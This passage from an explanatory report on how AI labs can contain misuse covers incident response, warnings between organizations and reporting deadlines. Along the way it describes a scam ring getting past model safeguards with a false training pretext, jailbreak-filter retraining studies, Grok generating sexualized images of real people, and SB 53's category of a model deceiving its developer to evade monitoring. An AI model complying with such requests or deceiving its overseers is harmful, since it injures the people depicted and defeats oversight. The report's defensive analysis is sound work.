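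The task force also defended the staff, writing that they had found it very hard at the time to tell a coordinated effort to discredit the election from "free expression by users who were afraid and confused". That difficulty is real, but it is a better reason not to delete groups than not to slow their growth, because frightened voters can still say anything they like in a group that grows more slowly.

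### Did the measures work?

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Meta to measure views of news articles from more than a thousand outlets. They report that the company made 63 break-glass changes to its news feed. From November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24 percent lower than before.

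The measures probably caused some of that drop, but it's hard to say how much. The public doesn't know when Facebook turned most of them on or off. In December 2020 the company said it had ended one well-known measure, a boost for authoritative news outlets, but the untrustworthy share stayed low for almost three more months. Other measures may have kept it low, or people may have wanted different news after the election. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could also have affected their estimate.

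Showing people less misinformation may not change their beliefs. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that cut volunteers' exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70 percent for several months. The cut had no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content. A 24 percent drop therefore probably changed few minds.

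But the experiment is weak evidence about January 6, because it changed the feeds of individual volunteers while everyone around them used Facebook as usual. A limit on group growth applies to everyone in the group and makes it harder to gather a crowd, whatever its members believe. Nobody knows whether keeping all the measures on would have prevented the riot.

Facebook could have learned more by lifting the measures one at a time, waiting several days after each, and restoring any whose removal made things worse. That would also have given it some idea of which of the 63 were worth using again. An AI lab that tightens several limits during an attack should lift them the same way and record the time of every change.

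### Disconnecting SolarWinds Orion

The US government had a similar problem in December 2020, but a much simpler tool. Russian spies had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organizations used to manage their networks. On the night of Sunday, December 13, CISA (2020) ordered all federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion or power it down. Defense One (2020) reported that the deadline was noon on Monday, which gave agencies well under a day.

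The first CERT could only make recommendations, but CISA can issue emergency directives to civilian agencies. Its SolarWinds directive was only the fifth it had issued. The directive did not cover the Defense Department, and CISA could only encourage private companies to follow it. SolarWinds had already released a newer version of its Orion software, but CISA told agencies not to install it without CISA's clearance. This made sense because the attackers had used the company's own updates to get in.

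CISA also required agencies with the right expertise to copy the affected computers' memory before disconnecting them. Agencies without that expertise were to disconnect them immediately. Turning off a computer erases its memory, which may hold the only evidence of what the attackers did. A lab faces the same problem when it closes an account, so it should first save the conversations and login records if that takes only minutes.

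The order deprived agencies of a tool for monitoring their networks just when they most wanted to watch for intruders. CISA could accept that loss because spies might have been using the same tool to control the networks.

Disconnecting Orion didn't remove attackers who had already created other ways in. On January 6, more than three weeks after the order, CISA (2021) issued further requirements for forensic analysis and reporting. By the time of the order, some agencies had been exposed for more than eight months, because SolarWinds had released the malicious updates between March and June. Even if every agency had disconnected immediately, that exposure would have been less than 1 percent shorter.

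### Retraining a filter during an attack

Disconnecting a product stops its good uses along with the bad ones, so a lab would usually prefer to block only the abuse. But a classifier may not detect a new kind of abuse until the lab has trained it on examples, and in the first hours the lab may have only one or two.

Rapid filter updating can get around this. The lab takes a successful jailbreak and has a language model write many variations aimed at different harmful requests. It then retrains the classifier on these variations and on ordinary harmless requests, so the classifier learns to tell the two apart. The new version should catch attempts that resemble the original but use different words.

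*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on six known types of jailbreak and three models. The researchers gave the defense one example of each type and generated 1,000 variations per type. The best of their five methods cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6 percent. When the researchers altered the attacks to imitate criminals adapting to the new filter, the reduction was 93.6 percent. A technique that had worked 250 times before the update would work about once afterward, and an altered version would work about 16 times.

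Most of the method's success came from the synthetic variations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12 percent of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with 1.3 percent when they used all the variations. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests, but it had trained on harmless conversations from the same collection as the test, so the increase may be larger in practice.

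The models in these tests, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but the limits that Peng and colleagues identified still apply. The lab must notice a jailbreak before it can train against it, and criminals who learn how the defense works may design attacks around it. The method is also better suited to misuse that takes many requests, such as running a scam, than to cases where a single answer can do great harm. In those cases, the lab needs a filter that stops the first attempt.

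Anthropic recently used a similar defense in response to the Amazon report. It retrained a classifier to target the reported technique, and says the new version blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases. The new version also raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say whether it used synthetic variations. It announced the result 18 days after the government's order, but spent some of that time reviewing the evidence with officials, so the training may have taken much less time.

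Anthropic has promised to move faster in the worst cases, such as when attackers are already using a jailbreak to cause devastating damage to a power grid. The company says it will then start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the jailbreak's severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it has examples to study, which it admits is a real drawback with customers.

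### Grok's image edits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a much more obvious problem in January 2026 and dealt with it badly. Its chatbot Grok has an account on Musk's social network X, where anyone could reply to a photo and ask Grok to edit it. In late December users began asking it to undress real women and children or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok complied and posted the results publicly.

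Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. Most of these came in about nine days, or about 200,000 images a day and more than 8,000 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated more broadly that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

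Detection was easy because the images were public and the victims were complaining. xAI controlled the feature and could have switched it off, but instead it introduced a series of partial limits.

On January 9 Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made images for people who hadn't paid. TechSpot reported the same day that the limit on X applied only to public replies to the chatbot, and that free users could still edit photos through other menus. Paying customers could continue as before. Their payment details might make them easier to identify, but that would do little for someone whose picture was already online. Lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims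 criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) reported that X announced a second round of limits on Wednesday, January 14. The company said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for all users, now including subscribers. According to DW, X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images were illegal. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok entirely.

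The following afternoon, more than two weeks after the trouble began, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter images by clicking on one, choosing the edit button and typing a request. X had said that only subscribers could create or edit images with Grok, but it was not enforcing that limit everywhere.

The January 9 limit probably removed many images from public view, but it left several other ways to use the same feature. xAI should have disabled edits to photos of people in every product on the first day, then restored them once it had a filter that worked. For a week, some people would have been unable to make harmless edits, such as touching up holiday photos. But at the average rate during the flood, each day of delay allowed another 200,000 sexualized images, and taking down a post doesn't remove the copies people have already saved.

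### Cartoons instead of photographs

A lab can sometimes make a feature safer without turning it off. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI refused to make images of real people, including politicians. The company estimated that ChatGPT rejected 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before Election Day, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024). Many of those requests were probably jokes or harmless illustrations.

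A milder limit is to draw an image as a cartoon, which ChatGPT began doing in October 2026 for images that show election interference or might discourage people from voting. OpenAI said this reduces the risk that people will mistake an imagined scene for evidence, while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. A satirist who asks for a politician stuffing a ballot box gets a usable drawing instead of a refusal. Because this limit does less harm than a ban when it is applied to a harmless request, OpenAI can use it more widely.

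A cartoon that gives the wrong election date may still mislead voters as well as a photograph would. OpenAI's rules prohibit using cartoons to interfere with elections, so the company still needs investigators to look for that kind of abuse.

### Harm that a lab can't contain

None of these tools work on an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their framework for this reason. They did identify a partial remedy, which relies on the fact that most large-scale AI use takes place in data centers owned by cloud companies. If a criminal rents hundreds of chips to run an open-weight model, the cloud company could shut down the operation. But investigators would first have to trace the harm to that customer, and the cloud company couldn't stop someone running a smaller model on their own computer.

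Users can also switch to another company's model. Suppose the lab closes the fraud ring's account, but the ring opens one with a competitor and is sending messages again two hours later. The lab has stopped all the misuse on its own service, but it has prevented only the 100 scam messages the ring would have sent in those two hours. To prevent more, it would have to warn the competitor before the ring opened the new account.

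Easy switching also discourages companies from restricting their products. A lab that withdraws a model may lose honest customers to a less careful competitor, while criminals find another supplier anyway. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that shared industry standards, regulation or financial incentives could reduce that pressure. Without them, a lab is more likely to choose a limit its customers will barely notice, as xAI did on January 9, even when it needs a stronger one.

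## How organizations warn one another

If the fraud ring moves to a competitor that also takes 24 hours to find and stop it, the ring sends another 1,200 scam messages, but only 50 if a warning lets the competitor close the new account within an hour.

CERTs and platforms have been sending each other warnings for decades. They usually had the technology they needed, but had more trouble knowing whom to tell, whether to believe a warning, and whether the recipient would keep it confidential.

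### The WANK worm and FIRST

Many of the people who fought the Morris worm in 1988 knew each other, which helped. Even so, *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) recounts that they sometimes wondered whether a supposed patch was really a virus, or whether the person on the phone was really from MIT.

In October 1989 another worm, called Worms Against Nuclear Killers (WANK), infected a NASA network and spread to computers in several countries. Several response teams existed by then, but they had no reliable way to share their findings. Researchers at different sites analyzed the worm separately, and small errors in their analyses kept them from seeing that it was the same worm.

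The first CERT and ten other teams set up a "CERT System" in 1990 to coordinate better. Nine of the eleven were US government agencies, and the name sounded American too, so in 1992 the group became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). According to FIRST's own history, differences in language, time zone and standards had also made it hard for the early teams to work together. That problem took longer to fix, and in March 1993 only five of the 21 members came from outside the United States, all of them European.

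To join, a team needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of at least two-thirds of the steering committee. It also had to explain whom it served, whom to contact, and how it could communicate securely. This was slow, but a member could then call a stranger on another team during an emergency and know that someone had already vetted that team. Personal ties still mattered. Slayton and Clarke describe how a manager at the first CERT got to know the founder of a German team at conferences and then vouched for the team.

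A case from 1991 shows why the contacts were useful. Two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers. NASA noticed the attack but needed people in Denmark to trace it. It told the first CERT and the computing center that ran the Danish research network, and the center identified the hackers with help from the CERT and the Danish police.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

People are more willing to send a warning if they can control who sees it. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that senders use to show who may see a warning. The current version (FIRST, 2022) has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

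| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organization and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Anyone who wants to share a warning more widely has to ask the sender first.

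The strictest label can keep a warning from people who need to act on it. If a lab's investigator gets a TLP:RED warning about a criminal's accounts, the investigator can't pass it to the engineer who would block those accounts. TLP:AMBER+STRICT would let the engineer see the warning while keeping it inside the company. TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with clients, but it is less clear who counts as a lab's client, because FIRST defines clients as people who receive cybersecurity services, and most of a lab's customers don't. The sender should say whether the lab may tell those customers.

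The labels also depend on goodwill. TLP doesn't cover encryption or storage, and the main penalty for a team that ignores a label is probably that other teams stop sending it warnings.

### Sharing centers

Some industries, including banking, health care and energy, have a permanent hub for warnings called an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Members report attacks to the center, which can remove the victim's name and warn the other members.

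A hub saves a lot of effort because each organization only needs contact with the hub. For 50 organizations, that means 50 relationships instead of the 1,225 (50 × 49 ÷ 2) they would need to contact each other directly.

Organizations that warn one another through a hub all lose their contacts if it closes. The US center for elections, EI-ISAC, was run by a nonprofit but relied on federal money, which CISA cut off in early 2025. That September the government also ended its funding agreement for a larger center serving state and local governments, and that center began charging its members. Small counties with little money for security are probably the most likely to drop out, and they may need the warnings most.

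### The Heartbleed experiment

Warnings only help if people act on them. In 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed gave academic researchers a chance to test whether they do. It affected OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, and let anyone on the Internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys.

The flaw became public on April 7. Most of the best-known sites patched it within a day, but on April 24 the researchers scanned the Internet and still found almost 590,000 vulnerable machines. They excluded devices that the owners probably couldn't patch and machines at two very large networks, then looked up contact addresses for the operators of the rest.

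The researchers then randomly divided the contacts into two groups. They emailed each contact a list of the operator's vulnerable machines and a link to repair instructions, on April 28 for the first group and May 7 for the second. They rescanned the machines every eight hours and counted an operator as having started to patch once at least one machine on its list was safe.

| Time after the first emails | Warned operators who had started | Unwarned operators who had started |
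|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, about one extra operator had begun to act for every eight warning emails sent. The second group caught up after getting its own warning, and within a couple of weeks about 57 percent of both groups had begun. The experiment therefore shows that warnings made operators act sooner, but not whether they raised the final total, because both groups were eventually warned.

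Seventeen operators answered a survey, and all of them already knew about Heartbleed. Most often, they had missed some vulnerable machines in their own checks or didn't directly control them. The respondents were friendly volunteers, not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that the list of vulnerable machines was more useful than the news of the flaw. Similarly, a lab that tells a competitor to "watch out for bank scams" is unlikely to change much, so it should send details the competitor can search for.

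More than one in ten of the first emails bounced, so a lab should test its contacts before it needs them. It also shouldn't assume that silence means nobody is acting. Over three-quarters of the operators never replied, but 59 percent of those had started patching within three weeks.

The case also shows the danger of telling everyone at once. Several major operating system vendors had no advance notice of the flaw, and on the networks the researchers monitored, the first attempts to exploit it came less than 22 hours after the announcement. When attackers could also learn from a warning, it should go first to the people who can fix the problem.

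### The Election Integrity Partnership

Four research groups, led by the Stanford Internet Observatory and including the University of Washington, formed the Election Integrity Partnership 100 days before the 2020 US election. They looked for false or misleading claims about how to vote or whether the results were legitimate. They ignored ordinary attacks on candidates.

The Election Integrity Partnership's *EIP Final Report* describes how each report, or ticket, moved through three levels of staff:

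1. A junior analyst saved the post, looked for a fact-check, and rated the severity as high, medium or low.
2. A senior analyst investigated where the claim came from and how far it had spread.
3. A manager decided whether to alert a platform, ask election officials for more information, publish a correction, or keep watching.

On October 13, for example, a civil society group reported a Facebook post with well-meant but misleading advice about marks on ballots. An analyst found that people were copying it word for word on other platforms. The team alerted Facebook and Twitter, told the nonprofit that ran EI-ISAC so it could inform election officials, and closed the ticket once the platforms responded.

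The partnership's 120 analysts worked in four-hour shifts. They logged 269 tickets in the first two months and another 240 in three days around the election. The platforms also responded much faster as the election approached. The partnership caused some of the earlier delay, because a ticket could wait hours or days before a manager showed it to a platform.

The partnership handled 639 in-scope tickets. TikTok responded to 90 percent of the tickets it received, Google to 89 percent, Twitter to 84 percent and Facebook to 76 percent. A response meant only that the platform was looking into the ticket.

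In December the researchers checked what had happened to 4,832 links from the tickets. The platforms had apparently acted on 35 percent. They had put a warning label on 21 percent, removed 13 percent, and hidden 1 percent behind a warning. The true share could be lower, since users may have deleted some of the missing posts themselves, or higher, since the researchers couldn't tell when a platform had quietly shown a post to fewer people.

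The main weakness was that a ticket often covered a single post, so analysts struggled to follow a rumor that died down and then reappeared on several sites at once. Facebook had the same trouble with the Stop the Steal groups. Labs should give each campaign its own record and add new accounts to it as they turn up.

### The EU's rapid response system

The European Union has a similar channel under its code on disinformation. Fact-checkers and civil society groups that have signed the code can use its Rapid Response System to send urgent reports to participating platforms around an election. The platforms then decide what to do under their own rules. The system operated for the 2024 European Parliament elections and several national elections afterward. It doesn't cover every large platform, because Twitter, now X, left the code in 2023.

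There is little public evidence on how well it works. The closest figure comes from Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that found 735 TikTok accounts impersonating parties or candidates during five elections in 2024 and 2025. After the group reported the accounts, TikTok removed 78.9 percent of them. That is much higher than the American figure of 35 percent, but impersonation is much easier to judge than a claim about how officials are counting ballots.

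### Were the reports censorship?

In 2020 CISA also helped election officials report false posts to social media platforms, a practice its staff called "switchboarding". Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the federal government in 2022 over this and other contacts with the platforms, many of them about COVID-19.

Critics argued that the government can't get a private company to suppress speech that the government couldn't lawfully suppress itself. Even when a federal agency's email is polite, the company knows that the government can investigate or regulate it. Critics saw the Election Integrity Partnership as part of this arrangement because the idea came from student interns at CISA and its founders consulted the agency before they started.

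The partnership's own figures partly support the critics. Fewer than 1 percent of its tickets involved foreign interference, while 72 percent concerned claims that undermined confidence in the results. Most of this was Americans arguing about their own election, which the First Amendment generally protects even when they are wrong.

The defense was that the platforms wrote their own rules and remained free to refuse. The partnership's figures also support this, because platforms took no visible action on 65 percent of the links. That is good evidence that the partnership's reports were not orders, but it is weaker evidence about reports directly from a government agency, and it can't rule out pressure in a particular case.

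The Supreme Court ruled on the case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, in June 2024 without deciding whether any official had violated the First Amendment. It held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, or the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that the officials they sued had probably caused the restrictions on their posts or would probably cause more. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office emphasizes that the three dissenting justices wrote of a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", though the justices were referring to posts about COVID-19, not elections.

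The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden consent decree 2026*, the agreement permanently bars the agencies involved, including CISA, from coercing social media companies. Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* describes a narrower ban, which lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs' accounts. Agencies can still share information with platforms or say that a post is wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat.

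Senator Eric Schmitt, who brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, presented the settlement as proof that the government had censored Americans (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*, 2026). DiResta replies in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (2026) that the settlement contains no such finding or admission. DiResta helped lead Stanford's part of the partnership and so has a stake in the dispute, but is correct on this point, because the two sides settled without a court deciding who was right.

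The dispute made people cautious long before the settlement. CISA stopped forwarding reports before the 2022 midterms. In late 2023, Meta said the federal government had not shared any information with it about foreign election interference since July, the month a judge first restricted such contacts. Some of that sharing resumed in 2024.

A better arrangement would let officials tell a platform that a post gives the wrong voting date, but require them to publish a record of every such message soon afterward. Officials with power over the company should not take part. AI labs should want similar rules, because a government that can privately ask a lab to cut off scammers could make the same request about its critics.

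### Weaker channels before the 2026 midterms

By the 2026 midterms, several of the federal offices that used to send warnings had closed or shrunk. OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm* (2025) reported that the FBI had disbanded its task force on foreign influence. Issue One's *America Exposed* (2025) also lists the closure of a State Department office that dealt with foreign information manipulation. The director of national intelligence had scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the intelligence agencies' hub for this work. According to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to election threats*, Republicans who backed the change argued that the center's work had suppressed conservatives' speech.

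Some contact between federal and state officials continued. The intelligence director's office named officials to coordinate on election threats, and state officials joined a CISA security call in August (Landers, 2026, *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*). But in October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* that states and companies were getting less federal help.

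States could replace some of the federal support they had lost. Minnesota hired private companies for security testing and exercises, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*, but its secretary of state, Steve Simon, said intelligence briefings were not something "we can just go to a store and buy". In a survey cited by Nextgov's *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026), 75 percent of state and local election officials said their governments had not provided enough money or staff to make up for the cuts at CISA.

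Regaining lost trust may be harder than replacing lost staff. After the FBI searched an election center in Fulton County, Georgia, it sent state election officials a routine email offering to discuss help with the midterms. Lyngaas and Perez reported that some federal officials feared states had become too suspicious to cooperate, even on ordinary matters.

AI companies need warnings about election fakes too. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, falsely accused Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims, making them look more credible. No one has shown that weaker federal channels were to blame, but someone who recognized the fake early could have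 helped by telling both companies.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives AI labs the beginnings of a sharing center. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from frontier models. The participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve a filter or prepare for an incident.

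The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that people often confuse three different activities.

| Activity | When it happens | Who is involved | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | All the time | Labs, researchers and governments tell each other | Learn and prevent harm |
| Incident reporting | After an incident that meets set criteria | A lab tells a government authority, usually because it must | Oversight |
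| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies an incident | The lab's own teams, with outside help if needed | Stop the harm and recover |

The distinction is useful because a regulator that receives hundreds of reports may have nobody who can respond to them. At a workshop that month, the Frontier Model Forum said it was not involved in mandatory reporting. But a warning about live misuse falls between the first and third rows, because a lab would be sharing information to stop it. The Forum's emphasis on ongoing exchange suits a monthly discussion of jailbreaks better than an urgent overnight warning.

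The agreement may also leave out ordinary crime. Members can clearly share a new jailbreak if the fraud ring uses one. But lying to the model about why it wants the messages isn't a jailbreak, and a bank scam isn't a large-scale danger to society. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that members would get information they could use, which is reasonable for a first attempt. Labs that want to stop criminals from moving between them will need a broader agreement or a second one.

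It also covers only six companies, and xAI, whose Grok caused the flood of sexualized images in January, is not one of them. The Forum says it wants to add more developers. It says the first year led to concrete improvements at its members, but it has not published how many warnings they exchanged or how quickly anyone acted on them.

### What a warning between labs should contain

The Heartbleed emails worked because operators could act on them right away. A warning about the fraud ring might look like this:

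| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What is happening | Someone is using our model to write fake messages from a bank, about 50 an hour |
| When it started | Monday at 2 p.m., and it hasn't stopped |
| How to find it | Three web domains, an unusual payment pattern, and a phrase that appears in every prompt |
| How it gets past safeguards | The user claims to train bank staff to spot fraud |
| How sure we are | Very sure that it is fraud, but not sure who is behind it |
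| What we are doing | Closing the accounts now |
| What you can do | Check accounts opened since Monday |
| Who may see this | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Whom to call | The duty officer's direct number |

A lab shouldn't keep the accounts open while someone fills in all nine rows. The first three rows are enough for a first message, and the rest can follow an hour later. Each warning also needs a reference number so a second lab can add its findings to the same case.

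### Why labs hold back

The details that make a warning useful are often personal. An email address or payment record may identify someone, and what they typed may reveal much more. Labs can limit what they expose by sharing the scam's web addresses and wording before anything about the customer. They can also exchange scrambled versions of email addresses, so that a recipient can check for a match without seeing the original, although anyone who guesses an address can scramble it and check whether it matches. The recipient should delete whatever doesn't match.

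Antitrust law is another worry, since the labs are competitors. If six companies agree to refuse a customer, it could look like an illegal boycott. It would be worse if their safety staff also discussed prices or release dates. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 law gave companies some legal protection for it. However, Congress let that law lapse for several weeks in 2025. The law was also written for attacks on computer systems, so it may not cover a scam that involves no hacking. The safest approach is for a lab to share facts and let each recipient decide for itself how to respond.

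For the customer's sake too, recipients should check their own records before closing an account. Suppose a lab flags 100 accounts to the other five companies and is wrong about five of them. If every company automatically closes the matching accounts, five innocent people lose access to all six companies' models and may never learn why. Recipients could briefly pause an account while they check, and the customer should have a way to appeal.

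A mistaken warning could also lead to a lawsuit from the customer. Even a correct warning could be awkward, because it might show that the sender had missed the misuse for weeks, or that the recipient knew about it and did nothing. The Forum says companies share much less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to rivals. It therefore wants governments to make sure taking part in a sharing group doesn't accidentally trigger a duty to report.

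The Forum's members would benefit from that rule, so lawmakers should keep it narrow. They could protect a company from penalties for warning another lab in good faith, but still require it to report the incident to the government if it is serious enough. Otherwise a lab could tell its competitors about a dangerous attack and use that as a reason not to tell the government.

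## Legal deadlines for telling governments

A lab can usually choose whether to warn a competitor, but the law may require it to tell a government. Reporting laws specify which authority to notify and by when, and often set a fine for missing the deadline. Most of these laws cover cyberattacks, but a few places have now passed reporting laws for AI.

### The rules in December 2026

India has one of the shortest deadlines. Since 2022, companies and public bodies there have had six hours to report a cyber incident to CERT-In, the national CERT. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organizations in sectors such as energy, health care and cloud computing to send a short warning first and fuller reports later. In the United States, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left CISA to write the detailed rule.

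The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice specifies how many days developers have. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their own deadlines for frontier developers.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
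|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, CERT-In directions | Companies, data centers and public bodies | Any of about 20 kinds of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems | The organization notices the incident or hears of it | 6 hours | CERT-In |
| EU, NIS2 | Organizations in important sectors | An incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | The organization becomes aware of the incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice | The national CERT or regulator |
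| US, CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organizations | A "substantial" cyber incident, or a ransom payment | The organization reasonably believes an incident has occurred, or pays | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | CISA |
| EU, code of practice | Developers that signed it | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach linked to the model | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
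| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident", which usually means death, injury or catastrophe | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | An incident defined much as in California | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | A new state office |

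Two of the six were not yet in effect in the autumn of 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. CIRCIA's final rule has been delayed repeatedly. Its target date moved from October 2025 to May 2026, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. CISA held more public meetings in June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*), and the next target was September (Nextgov, 2026, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*). The rule was still pending on September 28, when Poireault (2026) wrote in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that key details remained uncertain.

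The other four apply now, with some qualifications. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and many EU countries passed theirs late. The EU code binds only the developers that signed it, but the AI Act's duty to report also covers those that didn't. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

The cyber rules mostly put the duty to report on the organization under attack, while the AI rules put it on the developer. Suppose a hacker uses a lab's model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital has to report the break-in but may not know that the hacker used a model. The lab can see the hacker's conversations with the model, but it may have no duty to report until the damage is severe.

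### What starts the clock

The event that triggers a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length, though people tend to compare these laws by length. Say the attack on the hospital runs from Monday to Sunday. The lab notices it on Tuesday, the thief gets in on Saturday, and the hospital confirms the following Wednesday that it has lost patient records.

Under a law that allows 24 hours from confirmed harm, the government would receive a report on Thursday, four days after the attack ended. Under one that allows 72 hours from reasonable suspicion, it would receive the report six days sooner, despite the longer deadline. That would be the first Friday, the day before the break-in, when the government could still warn the hospital.

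SB 53 is closer to the first kind of law. It lists four types of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
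- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt, and it concerns the model's own behavior, not a criminal's. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't apply to criminal misuse that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident, since nobody reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

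The EU code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and a developer must report one if it reasonably suspects that its model caused it. The espionage campaign would probably have qualified once the first break-in succeeded. But the code doesn't require a report before a breach, so a lab that caught the attackers on Tuesday could wait until Saturday to report them.

Lawmakers have decent reasons to wait for harm before requiring a report. A company can usually tell whether someone has died, and a court can check. "Reasonable suspicion" is much harder to define, and a company afraid of a fine may report every odd conversation. An early report may also name a user who turns out to be innocent. These problems are manageable if companies must report only misuse that could cause serious harm, and if the first report describes the activity without identifying the user.

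One of the ShinyHunters break-ins took about three hours, so even a deadline as short as India's six hours would have been too late to save that victim. In attacks this fast, the lab has to contain the misuse itself and phone the victim directly.

### Too many early reports

Early triggers and short deadlines can bring in more reports than the receiving authority can handle. CERT-In recorded about two million incidents in 2024, or roughly 5,600 a day, though it found many of them itself. CISA estimated in 2024 that CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organizations, which would file more than 200,000 reports over 11 years. That is only about 50 a day, but a report on an ongoing attack could still easily wait behind the others.

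Reports written in the first few hours also tend to contain little detail. The company may know that someone got in but not how, what they took or whether they have left. If the law requires a complete report that early, staff have to stop containing the incident to write down guesses.

NIS2 splits the report into stages. The 24-hour warning only has to state whether the organization suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The 72-hour notice adds a first assessment of severity and any technical clues that would help others find the attackers. The final report explains the likely cause and the repairs. NIS2 also requires the authority to reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and to give practical advice if the organization asks for it, so companies have a selfish reason to report early.

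Reporting in stages saves regulators reading time. Suppose a regulator gets 1,000 reports a month, and a full report takes three hours to read while an early warning takes ten minutes. Reading 1,000 full reports would take 3,000 hours, while reading 1,000 early warnings would take about 167 hours.

| System | Reading time per month | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 full reports | 3,000 h | 94 |
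| 1,000 early warnings, then 50 full reports on the worst cases | 317 h | 10 |

The saving depends on choosing the right 50 from a few lines of text. Each early warning should therefore include a severity rating and indicate whether the harm is ongoing, so that staff can read the serious, ongoing cases first and leave the rest until morning.

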